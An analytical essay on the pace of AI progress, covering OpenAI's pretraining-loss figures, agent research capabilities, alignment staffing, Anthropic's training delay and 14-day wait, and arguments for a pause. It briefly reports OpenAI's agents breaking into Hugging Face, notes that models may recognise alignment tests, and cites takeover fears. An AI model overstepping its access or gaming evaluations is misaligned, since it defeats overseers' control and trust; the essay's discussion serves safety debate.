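On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8.

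In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

The sevenfold increase partly reflects how little pretraining had improved before, and does not mean that models are becoming more capable seven times faster. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mainly through later stages of training, such as learning to reason. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the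 models on a small amount of text.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, though probably not fast enough to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining. This is the imbalance Carlsmith feared when he compared the capability and safety feedback loops.

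Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. This would make the pace of capability research depend on progress in alignment research. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as enough progress in alignment, which is much harder to measure than loss.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

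OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

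OpenAI also says it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems would build the next without human involvement.

The company's internal measurements show that its agents are still far from that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

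These results look poor next to METR's. METR found models that could complete 27-hour tasks half the time, while OpenAI's agents failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's internal data, that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because real work is much messier than automatically scored tasks. He also finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

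OpenAI's data still show rapid improvement. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, that length would have almost quadrupled over the same period. The comparison is rough because staff may give agents harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

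People still supply most of the ideas. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited all of them to people, but some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. These are impressions from one company, but they fit Pachocki's expectation that AI will speed up pretraining more than alignment.

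### How much of the labour goes to alignment?

OpenAI's figures for alignment measure effort, so they can't be compared with METR's estimate of how fast capabilities are improving. The workweeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came from new staff and transfers. Growth accelerated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

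The 77% increase does not measure what share of the company's work goes to alignment, or whether the extra work made any model more trustworthy. It also counts only human labour, which is a shrinking part of the total. In June, OpenAI's agents still did fewer hours of work than its people. By October they were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. If most of those agents work on capabilities, alignment could be getting a smaller share of total labour even though more people are working on it.

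OpenAI's figures for computing power do not settle this either. Monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it watches, according to irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026). That is a substantial amount, but it is used to watch existing agents, not to research how to align their successors, so it is not comparable with the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023.

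Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. More than 100 others are to follow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the staff being moved include leaders of capability research. Moving experienced people strengthens safety work and weakens capabilities work. But these numbers include people in security and misuse prevention, so they do not show how many will work on alignment.

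None of this can show which forecast is right, Christiano's that alignment would receive 5% to 50% of investment or his critic's that it would receive 1% to 5%. A more useful disclosure would give the share of agents' working time spent on alignment research, with security and monitoring listed separately. Measuring the pace of that research would be harder, because a better score on an alignment test may mean only that a model has become better at recognising tests.

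### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better security for the new model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

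Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment, and wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

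This is a deliberate attempt to separate the use of AI for alignment research from its use for capabilities research, although nobody can separate the underlying ability. For two weeks, alignment researchers have an assistant that capabilities researchers do not, which is long enough for some kinds of useful work. Anthropic's own agents needed only five days for their experiment on weak-to-strong supervision.

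The advantage is smaller than it sounds, however. Capability researchers can keep using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse, and some of the two weeks must go to checking whether the new model is safe to use. People also know least about the newest model, so they have the least reason to trust its alignment research. After 14 days everybody can use the new model, and the rule doesn't reserve any of its time for alignment.

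### How much time the measures buy

METR's trend gives a sense of what 14 days or six weeks means at the present pace. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so:

growth in time horizon = 2^(days ÷ 110) − 1

Fourteen days is about 0.13 of a doubling, or 9% growth, which would take a 27-hour time horizon to about 29.5 hours. Six weeks is about 0.38 of a doubling, or 30% growth, which would take it to about 35 hours.

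These figures are the progress to expect in that time if the trend continues. They would be close to the amount of progress Anthropic's measures prevent only if all research stopped, but Anthropic and everyone else are continuing their research. Also, the trend is for tasks with checkable answers, so a model with a 30% longer time horizon is not necessarily 30% more dangerous or 30% more useful for alignment.

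The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Growth in time horizon over the same number of days | Estimated delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Estimated delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | 9% | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
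| 60-to-90-day wait, kept up for every new model | 46% to 76% | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay adds a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. He attributes the small effect to Anthropic postponing a training run without stopping its research. Researchers can presumably still test ideas on smaller models in the meantime and apply what they learn to the January run, which should then produce a better model than a November run would have. The company loses some weeks of help from the new model but keeps most of its progress.

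The 14-day wait has a larger effect because Lifland assumes that Anthropic repeats it for every new model as progress speeds up. Each model then starts contributing to its successor later, and the delays add up. If Anthropic drops the experiment after one model, the effect will be much smaller.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same AI Futures Project forecasting model to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Their result checks how the model behaves but is not independent evidence that the model is right.

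They compare their result with Amodei's suggestion in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year would require waiting about 174 days before using each new model, roughly twice the maximum Amodei initially proposes. The wait might have to be even longer, because in their results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

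The training delay could still be useful, even though it delays dangerous capabilities only briefly. Its stated purpose is to make the next model better aligned and harder to steal, and six weeks of work by a larger safety team may achieve some of that. But the delay is far from the complete halt to capability research in Finnveden's estimate.

### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The article accepts this as evidence that the company moved something in its schedule, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

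The 14-day rule is harder to check than a training date because Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety research. Alignment and capability research also overlap so much that the company could follow the rule and still speed up its next model.

Outside evaluators could examine a sample of what a new model did in its first 14 days and report how much of it was alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and wants the law to require every frontier company to give them access similar to an employee's. METR's experience suggests that access alone may not be enough, because the public also needs to see the evidence.

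### The case for a longer pause

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that AI companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even counting the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up the work with AI.
2. Making the risk very small will therefore take many years of slower development.
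3. The United States does not have nearly that long a lead over China, so it probably cannot slow down enough without an international agreement.
4. A pause now would buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating one.

If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. This need not conflict with his earlier optimism about automated alignment research, because he could still believe it would work but doubt there is time for it at the present pace.

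Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

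A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) made the competitive argument with illustrative numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if anybody else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would give up the better odds. The logic is sound as long as the others would carry on. But it gives no reason to reject a pause that applied to everyone, which might improve on both figures under the same assumptions.

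Competitors have slowed down at times. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that chooses to wait falls furthest behind when its rivals are moving this quickly.

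In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or how it would discover that it could not. This is a serious gap in a case for continuing, because a company that relies on AI-assisted research to reassure itself could make the mistakes Bowkis and colleagues described and see no reason to stop.

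Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how much alignment research remains and how much AI can speed it up. If 20 years of work remained and AI sped it up tenfold, an extra two years would be enough. If AI only doubled the speed, the work would take ten years, and a 60-day wait before using each new model would make little difference.
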